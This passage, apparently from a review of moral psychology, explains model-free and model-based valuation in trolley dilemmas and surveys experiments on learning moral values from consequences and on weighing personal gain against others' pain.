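An influential earlier explanation, from the psychologist Joshua Greene, contrasts emotion with reason. In his account, pushing a man is violence at close quarters, which sets off an emotional reaction strong enough to override reasoning about how many people would die. Flipping a switch sets off no such reaction, so people choose the option with fewer deaths.

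Cushman objected that each side of the conflict involves both feeling and thought. Knowing that five is more than one would not move anybody to act unless they also cared about the five. The aversion to pushing depends on details a person has to work out first. It is stronger when the killer uses bodily force, and also when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. Cushman therefore argued that the two sides differ in whether people attach value to an action, such as pushing someone, or to an outcome, such as five survivors.

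### Two ways to value a push

Model-free valuation uses a value stored on the action. After each experience, the learner adjusts that value by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward that followed and the reward the learner expected:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r − Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that each time a small child pushes a playmate, the tears and scolding that follow count as r = −10. If the stored value starts at 0 and α is 0.2, it falls to −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and about −4.9 after three, and approaches −10 with further pushes. The state matters because pushing usually turns out well when the child is pushing a door but not a person.

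Temporal-difference learning handles consequences that arrive much later by adding the stored value of the learner's next action to the reward r. If pushing leads to a quarrel, and quarrels have ended badly, then pushing acquires a negative value even when the punishment comes several steps later.

The stored value contains no record of why an action is good or bad, so it can persist after those reasons no longer apply. Ayars describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Those with brain damage that prevented model-based control kept pressing it even when they were full.

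Model-based valuation applies the expected-value calculation from the wallet example to a mental model of what each action would cause. If each death counts as −1, pushing the man leads to −1 and standing by leads to −5, so pushing scores 4 higher. Flipping the switch also scores 4 higher than standing by, so outcomes alone cannot explain why people treat the two cases differently. Stored values could explain it, since most people have seen pushes end badly but have no such experience with flipping switches.

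In *Models of morality*, Crockett adds the values and puts the totals through the softmax rule. The model's third component, which this example leaves out, is a Pavlovian tendency to hold back from anything that predicts harm. Suppose "push a person" has a stored value of −6, "flip a switch" has a stored value of 0, and both actions have an outcome value of 4 compared with standing by. Pushing then scores 4 − 6 = −2 and flipping scores 4. At β = 0.5, about 27 percent of people would push the man and 88 percent would flip the switch.

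Those percentages look realistic only because −6 was a convenient choice. Researchers could reproduce any pair of percentages by choosing the right pair of stored values, so the model makes a prediction only if they can measure the aversion to pushing separately.

Hardly anyone has pushed a person off a bridge, so the theory also requires that people can acquire stored values for actions they have never performed. Crockett suggests that they learn by watching others, by being warned, and by imagining consequences, which can retrain a stored value. The evidence on watching is mixed. Ayars notes that some brain-imaging studies found prediction errors in the dorsal striatum, a region associated with learning the value of actions, when people watched someone else choose. Other studies did not, and the signals tend to be weaker than those from a person's own actions.

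Crockett also cites findings from neuroscience. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which may combine the two kinds of value, make fewer deontological judgments in cases like the footbridge. Raising serotonin increases these judgments, and so does stress, which makes people rely more on model-free valuation. These findings fit Cushman and Crockett's theory but do not favour it over Greene's, because an emotional reaction that competes with reasoning could produce the same results.

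### Pretend violence

If people store a negative value on violent actions, they should dislike performing them even when nobody can get hurt. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 108 people. One group performed five pretend attacks, four of them on a research assistant. They hit his shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica gun in his face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. In the fifth, they smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third performed harmless actions with similar movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. The experimenter stressed each time that the action was pretend.

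The researchers measured the resistance of participants' blood vessels, which rises in some kinds of negative stress. While contemplating the actions, people about to perform violence showed an average rise of 75 units, compared with 34 for those about to watch it and 29 for those about to do something harmless. The difference was present before the first action, when the rises were about 90, 31 and 30.

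The comparison with the watchers matters most for the interpretation because they saw the same apparent injuries. If imagining an injury caused the reaction, they should have reacted as strongly as the performers. But the comparison doesn't rule out social awkwardness as the cause, since attacking a stranger to his face is awkward in a way that watching an attack or slicing cardboard isn't. Performers and watchers also reported equally negative feelings afterwards, so the evidence for a special aversion to performing the act comes only from the physiological measure.

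*Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) describes a follow-up by Dillon and Cushman that partly answers the awkwardness objection. Participants pretended to harm someone in a typical way, such as pulling a gun's trigger, or an atypical way, such as pulling the trigger with a string. Both are odd things to do to a stranger, but blood pressure rose more when people contemplated the typical version.

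These bodily reactions were related to moral judgment. In *Simulating Murder*, participants with stronger reactions were less willing to harm one person to save several in imaginary dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32). An earlier experiment in the same paper found almost the same correlation (−0.31) between how strongly people reacted to a mental arithmetic test and how acceptable they thought it was to push someone off a sinking lifeboat. Mental arithmetic isn't associated with hurting anyone, so part of the link may come from a general sensitivity to stress.

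### Aversion to acts and aversion to suffering

A questionnaire by Miller and colleagues measures the two kinds of aversion more directly. Some items describe violent actions without their usual consequences, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a stage knife whose blade retracts. Others describe suffering that the respondent did not cause, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. People rated how much each would upset them and judged dilemmas in which harming one person saves several. The correlations between each kind of aversion and how wrong people thought the harm was were as follows:

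| Experiment | People | Aversion to acts | Aversion to suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire just before the dilemmas | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Questionnaire two to three years after the dilemmas | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Each person rated only one kind of item | 73 per group | 0.49 | 0.15 |

In the first experiment, aversion to acts and aversion to suffering both predicted judgments. But people who have just rated how upsetting stabbing is may carry that answer over to a dilemma about stabbing, so the second experiment separated the two tasks by years. Aversion to acts still predicted judgments, but aversion to suffering contributed almost nothing once the analysis controlled for aversion to acts, with a coefficient of 0.01 compared with 0.32 for aversion to acts.

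Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people condemn harmful actions partly because they themselves would hate to do them. If so, empathy with victims might matter much less for moral judgment than many psychologists have assumed.

However, the dilemmas may hide the effect of empathy, because someone who can't bear suffering has reason both to spare the man on the bridge and to save the five on the track. *Not just bad actions* (Reynolds and Conway, 2018) separated these motives using process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where harm brings a large benefit with dilemmas where it doesn't. Let U be the probability that a person follows the better outcome, and D the probability that a person who doesn't do so rejects harm as such. People then reject beneficial harm with probability (1 − U) × D and pointless harm with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Researchers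 can measure both rates and solve for U and D.

The motives can cancel out. A person with U = 0.3 and D = 0.5 rejects beneficial harm 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent of the time. Another person cares more about suffering, which raises U to 0.5 and D to 0.7, and also rejects beneficial harm 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 percent of the time. Ordinary dilemmas can't distinguish these two people, but the second rejects pointless harm 85 percent of the time and the first only 65 percent.

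Reynolds and Conway found this pattern in 558 people. With ordinary scores, they replicated the result of Miller and colleagues, but aversion to suffering predicted both higher U and higher D. The weak correlations in the table are therefore poor evidence that outcomes matter little.

The last experiment by Miller and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It avoided the problem by having only one victim, a terminally ill man who asks someone to kill him. One group rated how wrong it would be to kill him in each of 23 ways, from giving him a pill to shooting him in the head. A second group rated how much he would suffer, and a third rated how much acting out each method in a film would upset them. Wrongness correlated 0.68 with expected suffering and 0.66 with aversion to acting out the method. Suffering and aversion were almost unrelated (0.13), and together they accounted for 79 percent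 of the variation in wrongness.

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that people use both kinds of value. It doesn't show where the aversion to acting comes from, because nobody measured what participants had learned about pills or guns. People also seem to differ in which value they emphasise. *Act versus Impact* (Hannikainen, Miller and Cushman) finds that conservatives give more weight to the action, partly by imagining themselves performing it, and liberals give more weight to the expected outcome.

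One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people condemn an act because performing it would feel bad. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, people acted out a sacrifice with a device that gave them touch feedback, or in virtual reality with an object that felt like a human body. They chose to harm one person to save others more often than people who only judged the dilemma, although acting out the harm should have made them less willing. Earlier virtual-reality research suggests that seeing the potential victims makes their deaths count for more. In that case, the computed value of saving them may have increased more than the aversion to the act. The study also compared decisions with judgments, which can differ for other reasons.

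### Harm as a means and as a side effect

Bodily force explains only part of why people judge the footbridge case worse than the switch case. In another version, the man stands on a trapdoor above the track, and flipping a switch drops him in front of the trolley. People still judge this worse than the switch case, although the hand movement and the number of deaths are the same. The man's death in the trapdoor case is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect.

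Crockett explains this with Pavlovian pruning, the reflex that Huys and colleagues found in people planning moves for points. Suppose saving five people is worth +5 and one death is worth −1. Without pruning, both actions score 5 − 1 = 4. Now suppose a person gives only half weight to an aversive outcome and to everything that follows it in the decision tree.

- On the side track, the rescue does not depend on the death, so the two lie on separate branches. Only the death loses weight, and flipping the switch scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.
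- With the trapdoor, the trolley stops only because it hits the man, so the rescue lies behind the death. Both lose weight, and flipping the switch scores 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2.

More generally, if the person keeps a fraction k of the weight, the side-effect case scores 5 − k and the means case scores 4k. The gap is 5 × (1 − k), which is zero without pruning (k = 1) and grows as pruning gets stronger. With complete pruning (k = 0), the side-effect case scores 5 and the means case scores 0.

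The explanation needs no moral rule about means and side effects. It predicts that people who prune heavily will judge the trapdoor case more harshly than others do, and the side-track case slightly more leniently. A researcher could test this by giving the same people a planning task and a set of dilemmas.

However, the result depends on treating the rescue as a gain. Someone might instead count only the deaths, so that standing by is worth −5, the death of the one is worth −1 and survival is worth 0. Pruning then turns −1 into −0.5 in both cases, because half of 0 is 0, and the difference between means and side effects disappears. The account therefore needs evidence that people think of the five as lives gained. It also has to explain why people would prune in a dilemma that states every outcome, when participants in the planning task had to find the later gains for themselves.

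Cushman's explanation is that a person can store a value on choosing a subgoal within a plan, just as they can on moving an arm. Dropping the man through the trapdoor requires the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually led to distress and punishment, whereas diverting a trolley requires only the subgoal "divert a trolley", which has no such history.

### Aversive acts that nobody condemns

Ayars raises three objections to using stored values to explain deontological judgments. The first is that people dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. Ayars imagines Sam, who goes to the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. The robbery produces a very large prediction error, and Sam may never want to enter a café again, but he won't condemn other people for drinking coffee there. The same objection applies to the pretend attacks used as evidence for the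 theory, since participants presumably didn't think it immoral to hit a plastic pipe.

One reply is that aversion turns into condemnation only when the act also breaks a moral rule. Ayars takes this possibility seriously and cites a finding by Greene and colleagues that bodily force makes harm seem worse only when the harm is intentional. This reply keeps a role for stored values but weakens the theory's appeal, which came partly from explaining deontological judgments through ordinary learning, without assuming that people represent moral rules.

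It also fits the mercy-killing experiment well. All 23 methods were killings, so they already fell under a rule that most people accept, and aversion predicted how wrong each one seemed. The experiment is therefore evidence that aversion affects how strongly people condemn an act, but not that aversion alone can make a permitted act seem wrong.

Ayars also suggests that the causation behind the questionnaire results could be reversed. People with strong convictions against harm might find a stage stabbing upsetting because it resembles something they condemn. Miller and colleagues reply that expected suffering strongly predicted how wrong a mercy killing seemed but didn't predict how upsetting it was to act out. If condemnation produced the aversion, the most painful methods should have been the most upsetting to perform on a film set. This answers the objection well for judgments about particular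 methods, but a general commitment to the rule against harm could still explain some of the differences between people.

### Different histories, similar judgments

The second objection is that the theory predicts differences between people that researchers haven't found. If condemning the push depends on past experience with pushing, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Ayars points out that children as young as three condemn it. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence in games and on television, yet a study of 8,778 volunteers found men only slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person. Judgments also hardly varied with culture, religion or education, although exposure to violence varies widely.

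Ayars considers the reply that a small amount of experience may be enough. The update rule supports this. With the earlier numbers, the stored value of pushing is about −8.9 after ten bad experiences and −9.9 after twenty, so doubling the exposure barely changes it. The final value depends on how badly pushing turns out on average. Comparing people who have seen more or less violence is therefore a weak test. A better test would compare people for whom pushing usually turned out badly with people for whom it usually turned out well.

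After this reply, the stored-value explanation still needs positive evidence. If nearly everyone reaches the same value in early childhood, differences in judgment can't show whether people learned that value, and an inborn aversion to violence would predict the same agreement. Experiments can avoid this problem by controlling what people learn. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) did this in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* and changed people's moral choices. If participants had learned by storing new values on harmful actions, their aversion to pretend harm should have changed too. It didn't change significantly, which counts against the stored-value explanation.

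The theory also predicts that typical ways of harming people seem worse than unusual ones. Against this, Ayars cites another result from Greene and colleagues, in which people were just as likely to condemn pushing the man with a long pole as pushing him by hand, though few can have any experience of people being attacked with poles. Ayars also suspects that a light nudge to a man already balanced on the edge would seem as bad as a hard shove, which would be surprising if stored values track how much pushes usually hurt.

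A defender could answer that the stored value belongs to "push a person", regardless of the tool or force used. Cushman's theory allows values on actions at any level of abstraction, including "harm a person". Without abstract values, the theory could not explain why people condemn slipping poison into a drink to save five others, because putting something in a drink is normally harmless. Miller and colleagues found some support for abstract values. Aversion to pretend violence correlated with condemnation of harm even in dilemmas without violent movement (0.31, compared with 0.38 in dilemmas with violent movement), though the link was only marginally significant after they controlled for age, gender, religiosity and sensitivity to other annoyances.

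However, abstraction makes the theory harder to test. If people judge typical methods of harming to be worse, researchers can attribute the value to the method, and if people don't, researchers can attribute it to harming in general. A model must specify the level of abstraction in advance to make a prediction.

A value on an action is also harder to tell from a value on an outcome when the outcome is part of the action's definition. Miller and colleagues express the difference as "I don't like doing harm" versus "I don't like harm, so I won't do it". Researchers can remove the harm from pulling a gun's trigger and see whether the aversion remains, but "harm a person" without the harm is a different action. They can instead compare doing harm with allowing the same harm. People generally judge doing it to be worse, as expected if the value is on the action.

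### Intended and foreseen harm

Ayars's third objection concerns Cushman's explanation of means and side effects, in which the subgoal "harm a person" has a worse history than the subgoal "divert a trolley." But anyone who flips the switch also knowingly harms a person, so the relevant comparison is between harming someone as a goal and doing something that one knows will harm someone. It isn't clear why the first should have the worse history, since the victim suffers in both cases.

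The idea that people store values on abstract actions helped explain the poisoned drink, but it creates a problem here. If people store a negative value on "harm a person", that value should count against flipping the switch too. The theory needs one of two further assumptions to distinguish the two cases.

An account based on stored values could assume that they apply only to what a person is trying to achieve, but Miller and colleagues themselves say that people can store values on actions defined by their foreseen consequences. Ayars also argues that ignoring side effects would be a strange way to learn. Someone who has burned a hand should hesitate to reach into a fire for dropped food, even though touching the fire is not the goal.

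An experiment by Cushman and Adam Morris comes closest to supporting this assumption. Participants chose between numbers. Choosing 1 or 3 usually led to a blue state, but 1 occasionally led to an unexpected green state with a high reward. After that reward, participants were more likely to choose 3, as though they had stored the reward on "get to blue" rather than on the number they picked. So people can store values on actions defined by their results. But participants both aimed for blue and expected it, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

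Alternatively, the theory could assume that causing harm intentionally leads to worse outcomes for the actor than causing it as a foreseen side effect. Ayars considers whether intended harm hurts the victim more. One study found that people feel more pain when someone hurts them on purpose, but it compared intended harm with accidents, not with foreseen side effects. Parents and courts might also punish intended harm more severely. Ayars doubts that this happens often enough, because people excuse a foreseen harm only when it is unavoidable and the benefit outweighs it. For example, a child who grabs a toy from a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, still gets into trouble.

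This is the most serious of the three objections, because the replies to the other two still give stored values a role. Ayars acknowledges that it applies less to Crockett's pruning account, which doesn't depend on a history of punishment. For Cushman's version, Ayars asks for an experiment in which people learn a value for a result when it is their goal, but not when the same result is an obvious side effect of pursuing another goal.

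## Experiments on learning moral values from consequences

Researchers can study how people acquire moral values by teaching them something new and recording every outcome. Most such experiments test whether people store values for actions or compute them from outcomes. Cushman (2013) based a theory of moral judgment on this distinction in *Action, Outcome, and Value*.

### The two-step task

The standard way to separate the two kinds of learning is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Suppose a participant chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a red room 70 percent of the time and to a blue room 30 percent of the time, and the right door does the reverse. Each room's chance of a good outcome drifts slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

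Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose a participant opens the left door, unexpectedly lands in the blue room and gets a good outcome there. A purely model-free learner raises the value stored for the left door and tends to open it again. A purely model-based learner raises its estimate of the blue room's value and switches to the right door, which leads there more reliably. If the good outcome had come in the red room, where the left door usually leads, both learners would have repeated their choice.

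Most people fall somewhere between these extremes, so researchers fit a weighted average:

Q(a) = w × Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(a)

Q_MB(a) is the model-based value of choosing door a, Q_MF(a) is the model-free value, and w is the weight on model-based learning. Suppose all values start at 0, the good outcome counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. After the surprise in the blue room, the left door has a model-free value of 0.5 and the right door still has 0. The blue room is now worth 0.5, so the model-based values are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the left door and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the right. With w = 0.5, the totals are 0.325 for the left door and 0.175 for the right, so the person still prefers the left door and would switch only if w were above about 0.71.

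Researchers therefore measure how often people repeat a choice over many trials, rather than waiting for them to switch outright. Repeating choices more after good outcomes, whether the transition was common or rare, is evidence of model-free learning. If good outcomes encourage repetition more after common transitions than after rare ones, that is evidence of model-based learning.

### Shocks to oneself and to someone else

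*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) used painful electric shocks as the bad outcome. In some blocks of trials the participant would receive the shocks, and in others a stranger would. At the end, the researchers delivered a tenth of the accumulated shocks. The analysis covered 36 people, who each completed up to 272 trials.

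People used both kinds of learning for both recipients, but the average w was 0.55 for shocks to themselves and 0.45 for shocks to the stranger. This difference alone doesn't show whether people were more model-free or less model-based when learning for the stranger, because raising one share lowers the other. A separate analysis of repeated choices suggests they were more model-free. People were more likely to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, whether the transition was common or rare. After trials without a shock, the recipient had no detectable effect on whether people repeated their choice.

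People may put less effort into planning for a stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because less effort should also have changed behaviour after trials without a shock, and participants took equally long to decide for either recipient. They don't rule it out, or the possibility that hurting someone distracts people. People who have just hurt a stranger may also want to do something different next time, which would look model-free even if they had stored no lasting value.

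The links between model-free learning and moral judgment were mixed. As the theory predicts, people who were more model-free when learning for the stranger were also more opposed to harming an innocent person to help several others (a correlation of 0.37). The theory also predicts that model-free learners will condemn the actions that would feel worst to perform. But when participants judged how wrong 23 harmful actions were, several measures of model-free learning correlated with sensitivity to the victim's suffering, and none correlated significantly with sensitivity to how the action would feel. Correlations from 36 people are imprecise, but those for the 23 actions do not support equating model-free learning with an aversion to certain acts. This may be because model-free learning itself responds to recent outcomes.

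### Model-based learning and utilitarian judgment

*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) used larger samples. In four of its studies, 1,096 people completed a two-step task and judged 20 dilemmas a few months later. For the task, some people chose spaceships to search for treasure, while others chose doors to rooms where a button gave an imaginary person a shock, shown by a photograph of a face in pain.

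Two of the studies used a newer version of the task without rare transitions, so each choice always leads to the same place. Trials begin from either of two starting points. A model-based learner who finds a good place from one starting point can work out how to reach it from the other, while a model-free learner has to learn each route separately.

Patil and colleagues scored the dilemmas with process dissociation, which separates a tendency to follow the better outcome (U) from a tendency to reject harm as such (D). Cushman's theory predicts that people with a higher w will have a higher U. They describe the support for this as modest, and the strength of the relationship depended on the version of the task. The result was clearer when they pooled w with other measures of reasoning, such as logic problems and questionnaires about thinking style. Better reasoners then had a higher U, but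 reasoning had no overall relationship with D.

The result for D does not fit the theory well, because if stored values make people reject harm, those who rely on them more should have a higher D. Lockwood and colleagues used a questionnaire that gave a single score for opposition to harming one person to help others, so it could not separate a high D from a low U. Since w was related to U, if to anything, the correlation they found may have arisen because their model-free learners differed in U. Correlations of this kind also can't show that model-based computation produces utilitarian judgments, because both may depend on a general ability to reason.

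### Separate expectations for money and pain

The outcomes in these tasks differed along a single dimension, such as the presence of a shock or the amount of treasure. When a choice brings money to one person and pain to another, a learner could immediately combine the two outcomes into a single value or keep a separate expectation for each. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) tested which of these people do in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*.

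In an online experiment, 79 participants repeatedly chose between two symbols. The "lucrative" symbol had an 80 percent chance of bringing the larger sum of money and, independently, an 80 percent chance of giving someone else a painful shock. The "considerate" symbol usually brought less money and a painless shock. After each choice, participants saw the sum and a video of a person's face reacting to the shock. The researchers falsely told them that someone in the laboratory would receive some of these shocks. Of the participants, 29 clearly favoured the considerate symbol, 24 favoured the lucrative one, and 26 had no clear preference.

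In some blocks, the researchers announced after ten trials that either the money or the shocks would stop. They then looked at the next choice, which participants made before seeing any new outcome. Someone who has stored only a combined value for each symbol can't remove the part that no longer applies, and should choose as before.

An example shows how the predictions of three models differ. Count a good outcome as +1 and a bad one as −1, and take someone who gives money a weight of 0.2 and the other person's pain a weight of 0.8. Once this person has learned the odds, the considerate symbol has an expected value of −0.6 for money and +0.6 for pain, and the lucrative symbol has the opposite. The weighted totals are 0.36 and −0.36, so with the softmax rule at β = 2 the person picks the considerate symbol 81 percent of the time under every model. When the shocks stop, the models disagree:

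| What the person has stored | Considerate symbol now worth | Lucrative symbol now worth | Choices of the considerate symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined value | 0.36 | −0.36 | 81% |
| Separate expectations, weighted only at the time of choice | −0.6 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Separate expectations, weighted as the person learns them | −0.12 | 0.12 | 38% |

Real participants behaved most like the last row. People with a clear preference began choosing each symbol about half the time when the outcome they cared about more disappeared, but hardly changed their choices when the other outcome did. The three models had fitted the first ten choices about equally well, so only the choices made after an outcome disappeared could distinguish them.

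The experiment gives strong evidence against a single combined value, but weaker evidence about when people apply the weights. Fornari and colleagues assumed that people stop weighting an outcome once it no longer conflicts with another. If people keep weighting it, the model in the second row makes almost the same predictions as the one in the third. But participants' own estimates suggest that preferences affect learning. When asked how often each symbol led to each outcome, people who favoured the considerate symbol reported a difference between the symbols that was 18 percentage points larger for shocks than for money. Among people who favoured the lucrative symbol, the difference was 9 points larger for money. Both groups had learned something about the outcome they cared less about.

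Brain imaging of another 25 people also distinguished an outcome from the importance a person gives it. In a network that responds to other people's pain, activity tracked how far the shocks differed from expectation, and the person's preferences had no detectable influence. In part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the response to this difference did depend on those preferences. The sample was too small to rule out a weak influence of preferences in the pain network.

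A model of moral learning therefore needs at least two stored quantities for each action in this task, and weights for combining them. A person who stored only a single moral score could not adjust when one consideration was removed. The task does not establish how many components people keep in ordinary life. It presented money as a number and pain as a face, which made them easy to tell apart, and Fornari and colleagues acknowledge that the removal trials may have encouraged people to track the two separately. They suggest testing many people with only one removal trial each.

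A person could also keep outcomes separate without planning through a decision tree, by learning one expectation for money and another for pain through trial and error. This would reconcile the result with the largely model-free learning that Lockwood and colleagues observed.

### Learning when to trust a moral rule

Maier and colleagues proposed that people learn from experience how much to rely on moral rules and how much on cost-benefit reasoning. Cost-benefit reasoning here means comparing the most obvious outcomes by how many people they affect and how likely they are, even if the result goes against a rule. In four experiments with a total of 2,328 participants, people worked through 13 realistic dilemmas and saw the outcome of each decision before moving on to the next.

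One dilemma takes place on a sinking ferry. A man has frozen on a rope ladder, blocking the way out. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people behind him escape. For participants in one group, pushing him saves everyone else, and if he is left there, they all drown. In the other group, the man soon falls off by himself if nobody pushes him, and the others escape, but pushing him brings the ladder down and everyone dies. Across all 13 dilemmas, cost-benefit reasoning always succeeded for one group and following the rule always succeeded for the other.

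In the first experiment, where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, the share of people choosing the option it favored rose from 51.8 percent in the first dilemma to 68.2 percent in the last. Where rules succeeded, that share fell from 55.7 to 44.3 percent. The change in choices appeared in all four experiments. People's ratings of the actions' moral rightness changed less, and not reliably in every experiment, so learning from experience may change moral decisions and moral judgments at different rates.

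Participants might have learned only whether it was better to act or to refrain. To separate this from learning about strategies, Maier and colleagues made acting the cost-benefit option in eight dilemmas and the rule-following option in five. Suppose someone pushed the man off the ladder, saved the passengers, and must now decide whether to quit a job testing vaccines on animals. They will quit if they learned only that acting turns out well, but stay if they learned to trust cost-benefit reasoning, because the vaccines could save many more animals than the research harms.

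The researchers built models of learning about strategies and about actions, each in a model-free and a model-based form. The model-free form stores a value for each strategy and updates it with a prediction error based on the participant's rating of how good the outcome was. The model-based form estimates the probability that each strategy will lead to a good outcome. For example, someone might begin as though each strategy had succeeded twice and failed twice. Three successes with cost-benefit reasoning then raise its estimated chance of success from 2/4 to 5/7 (about 0.71), while the estimate for following rules stays at 2/4. The models of action learning do the same for acting and not acting.

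Where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, strategy learning best explained 85 to 93 percent of participants in the three experiments that used the models. Where rules succeeded, it best explained only 28 to 42 percent, and action learning explained most of the rest. Maier and colleagues suggest that cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while there are many moral rules. Someone who learns that refusing to kill has good consequences learns little about whether refusing to commit fraud does. The action models are also crude, since they treat pushing a man and quitting a job as the same behaviour. None of the models allowed people to learn about a kind of action, such as killing or lying, so the comparison does not rule out this kind of learning.

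A model without learning was the best fit for only about 5 percent of participants, although roughly half of all participants had chosen the rule-following option in the first dilemma. Choosing that option is therefore poor evidence that someone believes in following rules whatever the consequences. Some people may follow rules because doing so has led to good outcomes.

### From imaginary dilemmas to real donations

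The second experiment also asked participants to divide £200 between two medical charities. One promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional research. The researchers promised to carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. People for whom cost-benefit reasoning had succeeded gave the infection-trial charity £97.70 on average, while the other group gave it £86.73, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The third experiment had 834 participants and three donation decisions, but found no significant average effect on donations. An effect appeared only among people whose choices showed evidence of strategy learning.

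Participants in the fourth experiment did the donation task an average of two hours after the dilemmas, in what appeared to be an unrelated study by researchers at a different university. Strategy learners from the two groups again donated differently, so they were probably not just giving answers they thought the original researchers wanted.

However, the researchers identified strategy learners from choices made after random assignment to a group. People who already favoured cost-benefit reasoning may have been easier to classify as strategy learners in the group where it succeeded, because they would have chosen it and seen it work. The strategy learners in the two groups could therefore have differed before the experiment began. Comparing all participants in one group with all those in the other avoids this problem, and shows a small, uncertain effect on donations. The effect on agreement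 with statements about harming some people to help more is clearer, at about half a standard deviation in each of the first three experiments.

### A trolley dilemma repeated 125 times

Most strategy learners in these experiments seemed to be model-based, and their aversion to pretend harm had not changed significantly. But the 13 dilemmas were not designed to separate model-based from model-free learning. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) therefore turned a trolley dilemma into a two-step task, which 130 people each completed 125 times.

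In one dilemma, a runaway wagon carrying explosives and pathogens approaches a junction. On one track it may fall into a reservoir and make about 100 people ill, 2 percent of whom would die. On the other, which the authorities have closed, it may kill a colleague. Cost-benefit reasoning favours the closed track, where one person would die instead of an average of two. The rules against killing and against ignoring a closure sign favour the reservoir. A faulty computer sends the wagon down the wrong track 30 percent of the time, and either track can end with nobody harmed.

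After a common transition, participants repeated their choice 90.2 percent of the time if the outcome was good and 87.0 percent if it was bad. After a rare transition, the rates were nearly the same, at 88.6 and 88.7 percent. People who use both kinds of learning should show this pattern, because the two favor the same choice after common transitions and opposite choices after rare ones. The average weight on model-based learning was 45 percent.

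Both effects were statistically significant but small, with odds ratios of 1.08 for model-free and 1.09 for model-based learning (1 means no effect). Participants repeated their choice almost nine times in ten regardless of what had happened, so the latest outcome explains little of their behavior. And because the dilemma never changed, they may have learned about the two tracks, or even the two keys they pressed, rather than about rules and cost-benefit reasoning. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge this and are planning versions with different dilemmas on different trials. The task provides evidence for a mixture of both kinds of learning but can't identify what people learned about, so the evidence that they learn about strategies still comes from the 13 dilemmas.

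### Values that people bring to the laboratory

Participants in all of these experiments presumably disliked pain and death already. They learned which symbol, track or strategy led to those outcomes. The results therefore concern how people attach value to new choices when they already care about the consequences. They don't show how a child comes to care about another person's pain, or how anyone acquires an aversion to pushing people.

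People also readily learn whatever a task rewards, as Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*. Their participants had to save one of two equally large groups of hostages, pictured inside the dots on a pair of dice. The computer marked saving the group on the die with fewer dots as correct for some participants, and saving the group on the die with more dots as correct for others. Participants learned these arbitrary rules and kept following them when the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, following the rule in some of the later choices would have saved fewer people, and participants then preferred to save more.

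A preference learned in the laboratory can thus be strong on one trial and give way on the next to a value people already had. Experiments on moral learning could include such conflicts and repeat the test after weeks instead of hours. They could also delay or withhold feedback. In the ferry scenario, participants learned at once whether they had saved the passengers, but someone who keeps a lost wallet may never find out what happened to its owner. Maier and colleagues expect other people's reactions to matter more when consequences are hidden or delayed.

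## How people weigh their own gain against harm to others

When people expect a choice to bring them money but cause someone else pain, they have to combine the two expected outcomes to decide. Most models multiply the value of each outcome by a weight and add the results. In the wallet example, halving the weight on the owner's interest was enough to make a finder who would have returned the wallet keep the cash.

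*Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning* (Qu, Bénistant and Dreher, 2022) reviews several models that differ in what they weigh against a person's own payoff. Inequity-aversion models subtract a penalty for unequal shares, with separate weights for having less and having more than the other person. Guilt-aversion models subtract a penalty for giving people less than they expected. A model of honesty reduces the value of anything gained by lying. Researchers estimate the weights from each person's choices.

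### The price of a shock

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, measured how people weigh money against pain. Suppose one option brings Δm more pounds than another, along with Δs more electric shocks. In the harm-aversion model, its extra value is

V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

The harm-aversion parameter κ ranges from 0, for someone who cares only about the money, to 1, for someone who cares only about the shocks. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to someone else. The softmax rule then turns V into a probability.

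In a choice between £10 with 7 shocks and £15 with 10 shocks, the second option offers £5 more for 3 more shocks. For someone with κ = 0.2, its extra value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4. For someone with κ = 0.8, the extra value is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4. At β = 1, the first person takes the extra money 97 percent of the time and the second 20 percent.

In this formula, V is zero when the payment for each extra shock is κ / (1 − κ) pounds, which is 25p at κ = 0.2 and £4 at κ = 0.8.

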